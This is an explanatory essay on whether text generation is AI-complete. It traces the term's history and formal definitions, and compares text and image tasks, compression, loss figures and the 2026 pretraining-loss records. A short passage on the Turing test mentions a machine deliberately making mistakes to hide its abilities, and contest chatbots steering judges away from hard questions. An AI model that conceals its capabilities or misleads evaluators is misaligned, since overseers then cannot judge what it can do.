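# Is text generation AI-complete? The difficulty of language and image tasks, and what it says about AI progress

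## What "AI-complete" means and which tasks are being compared

AI-complete is an informal term for a task that seems to require general intelligence, meaning the ability to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. On this view, a machine that fully solved an AI-complete task could do any other intellectual task. Researchers have applied the label to understanding language, interpreting images, translating, planning with common sense and many other tasks.

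Writing coherent text is often proposed as an AI-complete task. The argument is that an author has to keep track of people, objects, causes and motives to write a story or explanation that holds together over several pages, so a machine that does the same must understand the world. Sharpening a blurred photograph seems not to require this understanding, because the machine only has to fill in edges and textures that look right, which it can do without knowing what the photograph shows. People who accepted both claims concluded that good machine writing would mean general AI had nearly arrived, and that good image enhancement would mean very little.

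Whether that follows depends on what "AI-complete" means and how well a machine must write or draw for the task to count as done.

### Where the term came from

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked on diagram understanding at MIT in the 1980s, coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with NP-completeness in the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly turn every other problem in NP into it. So a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

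Turning one problem into another in this way is called a reduction. Reducing problem A to problem B means giving a quick procedure that rewrites each case of A as one or more cases of B, so that a machine for B can be used to solve A. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring. Since ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2, a machine that can square, add, subtract and halve can multiply any two numbers. "Quick" here means in polynomial time, which requires that the number of steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem.

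The first written uses date from the late 1980s. Erik Mueller, in a 1987 dissertation about a program that daydreams, called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and added that a solution to any problem in AI would solve all the rest. John Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, credited the term to Montalvo in a footnote and explained that it meant a problem as difficult as making computers as intelligent as people. Mallery wanted to analyze political text. The standard programs for this counted words and recorded which ones appeared together, which showed what values a speaker cared about but not the speaker's position on them. A program that understood the text would do better, but Mallery considered understanding unrestricted text AI-complete, so he thought the full solution might be quite distant. His group's program, RELATUS, had already analyzed more than a hundred pages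 written by players of a simple bargaining game, but the English had to be strictly literal and explicit.

Early lists of AI-complete problems included vision as well as language. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) reprints two of them. The first, from the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, has two examples, which are building a system that sees as well as a human and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. According to the entry, both may look like separate modules, but every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. The second list, published by Stuart Shapiro in a 1992 encyclopedia of AI, has natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. Shapiro included language because he thought understanding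 it takes encyclopedic knowledge. He was more guarded about vision, writing that interpreting an image may take general intelligence "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough".

Neither list includes anything like image enhancement, so the contrast between text and images was not part of the original idea. It appears when someone compares an ambitious language task with a modest image task.

People also applied the label well beyond these cases. By 2012 Yampolskiy had collected published suggestions that dreaming, foreign policy, machine translation, ubiquitous computing and keeping biomedical vocabularies up to date were AI-complete. Much of this usage means little more than "very hard", and the Jargon File summed the term up as "just too hard".

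### Attempts at a formal definition

Complexity theorists can prove that a problem is NP-complete because NP has an exact definition, but there is no exact definition of "the problems that people can solve by thinking." Attempts to formalize AI-completeness differ mainly in what they substitute for that class.

In 2003, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues defined hard AI problems for use in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. They counted a problem as hard if a given share of people could solve it, no current program could, and AI researchers agreed that such a program would be hard to find. Yampolskiy remarks that this definition settles hardness by democratic consensus. It is sufficient for protecting websites, but a problem stops counting as hard once somebody writes a program that solves it.

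*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) extends the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by letting it consult a human helper. In the simplest version, the helper answers certain kinds of question in a single step. In others, the helper takes time, errs with some probability, or does better when paid. The model describes a problem's difficulty by how the work is divided between person and machine. Reductions relate one problem to another. For example, understanding written language reduces to understanding speech, because text-to-speech software can read any text aloud. In an account of the project from the University of Illinois, Amir complained that AI researchers had split such problems into pieces and solved them separately, and so had missed the core computational issue.

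Yampolskiy kept the human helper and went for the full analogy. He imagines a function, HumanBest, that receives a string of characters and returns another, and that can do whatever any human mind can do. (A variant, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds.) An AI problem is any problem that HumanBest can solve. His two main definitions are then:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time procedure converts every AI problem into it.
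- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. People need not be able to solve it themselves.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, and in a 2013 chapter he made it the defining one. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges written messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. Yampolskiy's proof has two steps. First, people can produce human-like replies, so the test is an AI problem. Second, any other AI problem has a string as its input and a string as its solution, so the questioner can send the input as a question and expect the solution as the reply.

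He then argues that question answering is also AI-complete if questions may refer back to earlier ones, because a machine that answers such questions as well as people do can pass the test. He thought the machines of the day could already answer stand-alone questions well enough, and cited Watson, IBM's program for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Chess does not qualify as AI-complete, because few questions can be encoded in a starting position. A board has 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position can store at most 237 bits, about as much as thirty characters of text.

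The proof's weak point is the word "expect". HumanBest combines the abilities of every physicist, translator and poet, but a machine in a Turing test imitates a single person. That person will often reply "I don't know", and the machine can pass by replying the same. It may even have to hide some of its abilities. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, recall Turing's remark that a machine would need to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. A pass is therefore evidence that the machine has the abilities of some plausible person, who can do much less than HumanBest.

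Some logicians and computer scientists had already argued over the term on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought in *AI-completeness* (2007) that the notion was worthwhile even though nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete. His candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. Anyone who could do that, and could also produce the objects that such sentences say exist, could solve any problem that the logic can express. But Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can decide validity in every case. Joe Shipman replied, in *AI-completeness* (2007), that the task looked AI-hard, and would be AI-complete only if human reasoners can do something that no program can.

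### Turning a question into a text to continue

A Turing test has two parties, but text generation in its simplest form involves only a machine, which receives the beginning of a text and continues it. The reduction for the Turing test also works here with a small change.

1. Take any problem for which both the question and the answer fit into writing. It might be a conjecture that needs a proof, a list of symptoms that needs a diagnosis, or a chess position, in notation, that needs a move.
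2. Write an opening that makes a correct answer the natural thing to come next. A title such as "Examination paper with the examiners' model answers" will do, followed by the question and the word "Answer".
3. Let the machine continue, and read off what it writes.

The conversion adds a dozen words to the question, so it is a very quick reduction. If the machine continues every text as the best-informed author of that text would, it can answer every question such an author could. Trazzi and Yampolskiy similarly argue that if a machine gave human-like replies in conversation to any question of human interest, people could solve most problems of interest in AI by asking it.

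Everything depends on the "if". A machine that continues the examination paper with something that only looks like a model answer has written a perfectly natural page, but it hasn't produced the proof.

The reduction also leaves out tasks that can't be done through writing. A machine could write excellent advice on catching a ball without being able to catch one. A driver reacts within a second or so to a changing view of the road, and a written description of that view would arrive too late and omit most of it. Turing accepted this limit deliberately. He liked his question because it draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and mental abilities, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Turing test*. Yampolskiy gets around part of the difficulty by letting a helper program display a string as a picture or play it as a video. That works for a human reader, but a machine in the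 reader's place would need to see, which a program that only continues text does not do.

A system can also handle most cases of a task without handling all of them. A reduction can turn a problem in medicine or mathematics into a kind of text that hardly anybody has written before, and it needs a machine that continues such text correctly. Good performance on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that. NP-complete problems are similar. Deciding whether a round trip through a set of cities can stay under a given length is NP-complete, yet delivery firms plan good routes by computer every day, because the cases they meet are manageable and a nearly shortest route is good enough. Simple conversation programs also succeeded early on without handling every case. A.L.I.C.E., which picked its replies from a long list of canned answers, won the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest, three times between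 2000 and 2004. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that programs in such contests tend to steer the judges away from questions the programs cannot handle.

### Two claims under one name

Suppose somebody in 1990 called machine translation AI-complete. They might have meant that nobody would build a perfect translator before somebody built a general AI (the timing claim), or that anyone with a perfect translator could turn it into a general AI with little further work (the conversion claim).

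Writers have shifted between the timing claim and the conversion claim. The Jargon File says that the solution to an AI-complete problem "presupposes" human-level intelligence, which is close to the timing claim. Mueller's remark that one solution would bring all the others is the conversion claim, and so is Yampolskiy's definition. *AI-complete*, an entry on the AI risk discussion site LessWrong, covers both claims by calling solving the problem "equivalent" to creating general AI. It adds that people usually use the term to convey how difficult a problem is.

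The conversion claim implies the timing claim, so it is the stronger of the two. If a solution can be converted into general AI with little work, general AI will arrive at about the same time as the solution. The reverse does not hold. Perfect translation, for example, may well require broad knowledge of the world, and so may come late. But a translation system only restates what someone else has written, and nobody has set out how to get one to prove a theorem.

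Much of the informal support for the label is the argument that the task and general AI are both very hard and nobody knows how to do either, so they are probably the same problem. This supports the timing claim only weakly, because people can be badly wrong about which tasks are hard, and it doesn't support the conversion claim at all. The reduction above does support the conversion claim for text, because it gives a method for the conversion, but only for a machine that continues text extremely well.

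The two claims also fail in different ways. The timing claim for a task is false as soon as a machine does the task while there is other intellectual work that no machine can yet do. In the same situation, a defender of the conversion claim can reply that the machine has not fully solved the task, and the dispute is then about what "fully" means.

Timothy Chow, whose *AI-completeness* (2007) began the exchange that McCarthy and Shipman joined, used the term in yet another way. He called a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it would also produce solvers for every other problem that takes intelligence. The solver itself need not be good for anything else. Tic-tac-toe is not AI-complete in this sense, because people know how to write a program that plays it, and that knowledge doesn't help them write one that produces original mathematics. Chow thought that writing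 great novels was a defensible candidate, and first-rate original mathematics a more controversial one. He called the best Go programs of 2007 "hopelessly bad", and the techniques that had worked for chess did not seem to help. He still doubted that Go was AI-complete, and conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is.

Programs later surpassed the best human Go players, going from strong amateur to superhuman within months, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy note. This did not produce general AI, so the conversion claim would have been wrong for Go. Chow's own question is harder to settle, because the methods behind those programs, neural networks that learn from reward, have since proved useful well outside board games.

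### Language models, tokens and loss

The programs that now write text are language models, which produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training uses a vast amount of existing text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in that text gets a higher probability.

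Loss measures how well this has worked. It is the model's average surprise at real data, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its surprise at that token is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits and 1/8 costs 3. A model that gave those three probabilities to three successive tokens would have a loss of 2 bits per token. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N the formula is

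loss = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and each probability depends on everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

No model can bring the loss down to zero, because text is partly random. If a page records a hundred fair coin tosses, even the best possible predictor has an average loss of 1 bit per toss. This minimum is called the irreducible loss. The rest of a model's loss is reducible, and it measures what the model still has to learn.

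The same arithmetic works for images, where a token is a pixel value or a code for a small patch. A pixel with 256 possible brightness levels takes 8 bits to encode if the model gives every level equal probability, and far fewer if the model can predict it from neighboring pixels that are all the same blue.

### What counts as success

"The machine can write" has at least three meanings, and the argument for AI-completeness needs a strong one.

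Fluent text is the weakest level. It reads naturally to a casual reader who does not check the facts or ask a follow-up question. The reduction yields nothing at this level, for the reason the examination paper illustrates.

Human-level conversation means giving replies that a questioner cannot tell from a person's, even when trying to. The difficulty depends on the questioner. Turing made a modest forecast, quoted by Trazzi and Yampolskiy, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Five minutes allows a few dozen remarks, nearly all of them typical. A panel of specialists with a month could search for the rare cases that reductions rely on, and a machine that passed their test would have shown far more ability.

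Ideal prediction means predicting every text as well as the available information allows, so that the reducible loss is zero. The argument that a good predictor of text must learn to reason relies mainly on this sense of prediction. No person predicts text nearly this well, so in Yampolskiy's vocabulary ideal prediction is not one of the AI problems, and the most anyone could prove is that it is AI-hard.

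Image tasks differ from one another at least as much. The table lists five in rough order of how much world knowledge the usual test requires, with a comparable text task beside each.

| Image task | What the machine does | Usual test of success | Comparable text task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | Makes a larger, sharper image from a small or blurred one | Closeness to the original, or a natural look | Restoring missing letters |
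| Recognition | Names the objects in an image | Agreement with human labels | Sorting documents by subject |
| Realistic generation | Makes a new picture, of a face for example | Viewers take it for a photograph | Fluent text |
| Text-to-image generation | Makes a picture that matches a written description | A natural look and a match with the description | Writing to a detailed brief |
| Reasoning about a scene | Answers questions about an image | Correct answers | Answering questions about a passage |

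Super-resolution is the main form of image enhancement, and it always involves some guessing. If a program enlarges a picture fourfold in each direction, it has to turn every pixel into sixteen. Many different sharp pictures would shrink to the same small one, so the program returns a likely candidate. Under the usual tests, the result is acceptable even if the eyelashes it adds differ from the person's real ones.

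At the other end of the table, a vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, and the questions it is given have right and wrong answers. In 2015 Donald Geman and colleagues proposed a test of this kind for photographs of city streets. Their program asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a person in a certain part of the picture, whether that person is carrying something, and whether two people are talking. It chooses each question so that the answer cannot be predicted from the earlier ones. Answering these questions takes the sort of interpretation that Shapiro had in mind when he put vision on his list.

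The order in the table depends on the usual tests, and a stricter standard would change it. For example, if a photograph of a printed page is so blurred that half the words are illegible, a program can make it look sharp by filling the gaps with nonsense. But to restore the page as accurately as the evidence allows, the program must predict which words the author probably wrote. Ideal super-resolution therefore includes a large part of ideal text prediction.

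The claim that writing is a sign of general AI, but sharpening photographs isn't, relies on a strong definition of text generation and a weak definition of image enhancement. A fair comparison would compare fluent text with realistic pictures, and ideal prediction of words with ideal prediction of pixels.

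## Why predicting text well may require reasoning

Training teaches a language model to assign a high probability to the token that comes next. Spelling or grammar is enough to predict many tokens, but others depend on what a character wants, what happens to ice in a warm room, or whether a proof works. Once a model predicts the easy tokens well, it can improve only on the ones that require knowledge and reasoning. This is the strongest argument for calling text generation AI-complete.

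To test it, one needs to know how predictable text is and how well people predict it.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, tried to measure how predictable English is in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He used 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Counting how often each symbol occurs lowers the estimate to about 4.0 bits, and counting pairs and triples lowers it to 3.3 and 3.1. Tables of much longer sequences were impractical, so Shannon had a person predict the text instead.

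In Shannon's experiment, a person read the beginning of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, then moved on to the following letter. Shannon wrote down how many guesses each letter took. On one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times and the second another 8 times. The list of numbers holds the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the numbers back into letters.

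The counts narrow the entropy, which is the irreducible loss of the text, only to a range. Suppose the first guess is right in 80 percent of positions and the second guess in the other 20 percent. Every position might be an 80–20 gamble, which carries 0.72 bits. Or the guesser might be certain in 60 percent of positions and face an even choice between two letters in the other 40 percent, which gives the same counts but an average of only 0.4 bits. Shannon calculated the two extremes for real guesses made with about a hundred letters of context and got a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

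The upper bound of 1.3 bits holds for any guesser, because the text can be reconstructed from the list of numbers. The lower bound of 0.6 assumes that the guesser always tries letters in the right order of probability. A predictor that knew more than Shannon's reader could go lower. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, which reveals their probabilities as well as their rankings, and arrived at about 1.3 bits.

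### Compression in place of the Turing test

Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. Arithmetic coding stores a character in about −log₂ p bits if the program gave that character probability p. The loss in bits per character is therefore about the length of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of characters in the text. At a loss of 1 bit per character, a million characters fit into about 125,000 bytes.

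In 1999 Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes compression programs, proposed text compression as a replacement for the Turing test. His argument is short. Let P(x) be the probability that people produce the text x in conversation. A machine that knows P can reply to a question Q by drawing an answer A with probability

P(A | Q) = P(QA) / P(Q),

where QA is the question followed by the answer. Its answers then turn up exactly as often as people's do, and a judge can do no better than chance. An ideal compressor of conversations has to have these probabilities, so it could pass the test.

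Compression also has practical advantages over the Turing test. It needs no judges, anyone can repeat the measurement, and it gives a numerical score instead of only a pass or a fail. Mahoney later ran a public benchmark on a billion bytes of Wikipedia, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up a prize for a similar task. Both include the size of the decompression program in the score, so that nobody can win by storing the encyclopedia's text in the program.

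An ideal compressor could pass a Turing test, but a machine that passes the test need not be an ideal compressor. If a hundred replies to a greeting are equally natural, the machine only needs to produce one of them, while the compressor must assign the right probability to all hundred. The proof also applies only to an ideal compressor, so it gives no reason to think that a program with a loss of 1.2 bits is any closer to holding a conversation than one with a loss of 1.3.

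### What a model learns at each level of loss

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen tried to fill that gap by describing what a model learns as its prediction error falls. Branwen was responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just announced. The essay's rough figures are in bits per character.

| Loss | What the model has learned by then | What it writes |
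|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 values of a byte are equally likely | Random symbols |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes | Gibberish made of letters |
| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals | Mostly real words, with no sense |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other | Words on one subject, in no useful order |
| About 2 | Word order and simple grammar | Sentences that begin to mean something |
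| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, genres, longer-range links | A few sentences that sound human |
| About 0.7 | What people know about facts, causes and motives | Text at the level of a person |

The early stages of learning go quickly because the relevant examples are common. The letter "e" appears every few words, but a particular word may not appear in a dozen samples. Once the model has learned words, it can learn that "Washington" often follows soon after "Jefferson". It can then raise its probability for a "W" and, if the "W" appears, assign nearly all its probability to "ashington". Later, the word "after" in "Jefferson was President after" starts to affect its predictions. A model at this stage will sometimes mistakenly write that Washington was President after Jefferson.

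From here on, mistakes that any reader would notice barely change the average loss per character. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names go with pronouns gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, so its loss on "she" is 1 bit, compared with zero for a model that always gets it right. The sentence is 73 characters long, so this adds 1/73, or 0.014, bits per character. In ordinary prose, where such a choice might come up once in 300 characters, it adds about 0.003.

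Larger mistakes can add even less to a model's loss, because there are fewer chances to make them. A story is ruined if a man dies and then speaks ten sentences later. But if a model needs one extra bit every ten thousand characters because it can't keep track of who is alive, its loss rises by only 0.0001 bits per character. So a model with a very low loss must make almost none of these mistakes, and Branwen concludes that the last few bits are the most valuable.

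Branwen uses addition to explain why a model would learn to reason rather than memorize. A few thousand worked sums take less space to store than a general method of adding, so a small model trained on little text will store the sums. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 810 billion ways to add two six-digit ones. Past a certain amount of data, a model needs less space to predict the answers with the general method than with stored sums.

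Branwen had long found this argument logically sound but unconvincing. Learning to reason from text might require more clear examples of logical reasoning than exist. The models might also have to be impossibly large, or might keep learning names and dates without ever learning anything deeper. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it had learned to follow instructions and pick up new tasks from a few examples after being trained only to predict text.

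Another difficulty is that two models can have the same loss even if only one of them understands pronouns, unless their reducible loss is zero. Suppose a model gives every character 1 percent more probability than before, say 0.505 instead of 0.5. Its loss falls by log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits per character, which is as much as the other model gained by mastering the pronoun in the ice cream sentence. Slightly better guesses about commas, brand names and standard phrases can produce the same gain.

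### Bits, nats, characters and tokens

The table's figures are all in bits per character, but Branwen's figures for OpenAI's models use other units. He gives GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, a loss of 3.3 bits per token, which is the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity of about 10. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. GPT-3's figure of 1.73 comes from a fitted formula that uses nats per token. Branwen compared the two figures despite the different units and wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss.

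The drop is much smaller when the figures are in the same units. The last column is based on the rule of thumb that a token averages four characters of English.

| Model | Figure in the essay | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| A successor with 1,000 times the computation | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 0.45 |

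The loss fell by about a quarter from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the formula predicted a slightly larger proportional fall for the next step. This doesn't weaken the case for scaling. If anything, GPT-3's new abilities look more impressive because they came with a smaller improvement in loss.

The correction matters more for the comparison with people. In bits per character, GPT-3 scores about 0.63, slightly lower (and so better) than the essay's human figure of 0.7, though Branwen thought even the hypothetical successor would fall short of human prediction. The comparison is loose, because the two models' test texts differed and Shannon's readers had no capitals or punctuation to predict. But it suggests that models reached the human level of prediction years before anyone thought they could reason like people.

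### The argument from the limit

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous AI writer Janus, skips the intermediate levels and considers only what a perfect predictor would have to be able to do. If the loss on new text keeps falling toward its minimum, the model must eventually learn every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning, the pursuit of goals and all recorded knowledge. The model is not limited to the ability of the most capable author in the training data, because the texts together contain more about the world than any of their authors knew.

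Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, went further and argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list with lines like "8633, 89, 97", where the first number is the product of the other two, which are primes. Whoever made the list picked two primes and multiplied them, but a reader who has seen only 8633 has to factor it to predict what comes next. When the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but factoring the product is so hard that much of the encryption on the internet has relied on that difficulty.

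The task is hard because the list gives the product before its primes. If the primes came first, predicting the product would need only multiplication. Ordinary text also often gives the outcome before what led to it. A paper's abstract gives the results before the paper describes the experiment, and a chess record may name the winner above the moves. A good enough predictor of chess records, given the heading "White wins", might find better moves than the players it learned from.

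Yudkowsky also gives non-mathematical examples. A model has to predict in one pass what an author wrote over several days. It has to predict a speaker's mistakes, which is harder than making them. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that nothing in it would stop a model from improving past human level.

No predictor can work out everything a text reports. If biologists discover a new bacterium, its full description can't be deduced from earlier papers, so that part of the loss is irreducible. By contrast, a product fully determines its prime factors, and the only obstacle to predicting them is the lack of a fast method. The limit argument concerns facts of this second kind, and it shows that a perfect predictor would need extraordinary abilities.

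Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, agreed with the conclusion about the limit but doubted that we could learn much from it about real models. He imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by playing at random, which takes no ability. Judging a system therefore requires knowing how well it does the task, and GPT-4, the model under discussion, was nowhere near the limit. Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before any system reached it.

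Christiano also pointed out two ways a model could make good predictions about a news story. It can predict the outcome directly from its own knowledge, or it can predict what a person would write while thinking the story through, and so reach a good answer by imitating reasoning steps that work for people. He thought the second was the more useful way to apply such models to most economically important work. Perfect prediction would eventually require the first ability too, but the limit argument doesn't show which comes sooner.

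Capacity also matters, because a model of limited size improves fastest by learning patterns that are common and easy to learn. It gains little from finding prime factors or from modeling a stranger well enough to predict which nonsense word they will make up. A real model is therefore least likely to learn the hardest parts of ideal prediction, so we cannot infer from the limit argument how much general intelligence a model has at a loss of, say, 0.6 bits per character.

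### How well people predict the next token

Branwen's human threshold may offer a way around this. A model that predicts text as well as a person might also think as well as one, in which case it would not need to reach the limit.

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared how well people and language models predict the next token of a text. In the first experiment, people read the start of a text from the web and guessed the next token, and they were right about 30 percent of the time. A single guess doesn't show how confident a person is, so the second experiment measured probabilities. People saw the true next token alongside one suggested by a language model, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used many such answers to estimate human perplexity. In both experiments, people did worse than Ada, one of the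 smallest versions of GPT-3.

Ada was poor at arithmetic and soon lost the thread of a story. Nobody took it for the equal of a human thinker.

The main reason for the result is that the loss averages over all tokens equally. Whether an author writes "that's" or "that is" affects the loss as much as whether the hero survives, and choices of the first sort are far more common. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a human reader cares about the next word, which tests knowledge of a country. The loss counts "rainy" and "the" just as much, and a small model trained on billions of words has excellent statistics for those. The participants were also unused to text split into tokens and to assigning probabilities to the next word, and would surely have improved with months of practice.

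People did better where the choice of words depended on the story. LAMBADA, a test from 2016, consists of passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. GPT-3 guessed the last word correctly in at most 86 percent of them. But the test favors people, because its makers kept only passages on which human guessers had agreed.

An earlier estimate had put people far ahead on ordinary text too. In 2017, Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues estimated a human perplexity of 12 on a collection of news sentences. GPT-2 later scored 43. The researchers extrapolated the human figure from readers' judgments of whether sentences looked clearly human or clearly unhuman, without having anyone predict words. The ratio of those judgments was about eight to one for sentences that people had written. If the readers had never misjudged a human sentence, the same method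 would have given people a perplexity of 1, which would mean they could predict every word with certainty.

Together with the corrected units, the Redwood experiments refute the idea that human-level loss implies human-level thought, at least when "loss" means the average over ordinary text. Branwen's own threshold was stricter, requiring a model to do as well as a person "for every string". Such a model would have to match people on the ice cream, the dead man and the mathematics problem, and could not make up for doing worse on them by predicting commas better. The experiments do not refute the idea under this stricter threshold, but a single average cannot show that a model meets it.

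### Evidence that lower loss goes with more ability

Better compression can go with better test scores even if a particular threshold fails. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty public language models from different organizations on twelve tests covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematical reasoning. For each area, they also measured how well the models compressed recent text of the matching kind (web pages, program code or mathematics papers). Average test scores rose almost in a straight line as the compressed size fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

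This is good evidence that, among models built in broadly similar ways, those that predict better also tend to be more capable. But a correlation across models cannot show that one causes the other, since companies that can afford to lower the loss can also afford better data and more testing. The straight line also relates averages to averages, so it doesn't show which skills appear at which point.

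The line also failed to hold once companies began putting more work into the second stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the result is a base model. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers compare loss figures measured on the base model, so those figures don't reflect anything a model gains in the second stage.

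*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open models came without better text prediction. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, all released for free download between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, to the base model's loss and the release date. Together, these accounted for 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the progress came without any improvement in prediction, though the margin of error runs from 35 to 75 percent.

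### The 2026 pretraining-loss record

Leading companies had kept their loss figures secret for years until Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He wanted companies to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Mahoney had made a similar proposal in 1999, and OpenAI had spent years testing it.

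The record covers 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, tested on program code from OpenAI's own systems that they had not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart's "log-perplexity" is the loss computed with natural logarithms, so the unit is nats per token. GPT-4o, from 2024, scores about 0.90 nats, or 1.30 bits, per token, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41 percent. These figures cannot be compared directly with Shannon's, because code is a different kind of text and a token is longer than a letter.

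Several models with nearly the same loss had very different abilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied to Pachocki and published Anthropic's loss curve too. Kaplan agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the underlying figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

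| OpenAI model | Loss, nats per token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

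These numbers are consistent with the argument that a model needs reasoning ability to reach a very low loss, because the argument allows for other sources of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, as the argument would suggest, while o3 outscored both by gaining ability in another way. According to Faisal, Kaplan similarly said that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its abilities but no maximum. A model with a very low loss and poor abilities would be a counterexample, but neither company's data includes one.

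It remains unclear what reinforcement learning adds. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model its knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. If so, much of o3's ability may come from things its base model had already learned in order to predict text. But the equal losses are just as consistent with reinforcement learning teaching new skills. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the base models could already do with the best possible prompts, which loss does not measure.

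The loss on OpenAI's models suddenly began to fall faster in February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until that month and by 0.156 nats a year afterward, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a new model assigned to the correct token grew by 2 percent a year before the change and by 17 percent a year after it.

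The contrast is partly due to how little pretraining had improved in the preceding years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, but nearly all of the gain came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

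There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that change came two years before the 2026 bend and seems unlikely to explain it. Recent models also train on more code, which could raise their scores on a test that uses code. This worry is less pressing because Ivanov found similar results when measuring loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, although those measurements were of other companies' models.

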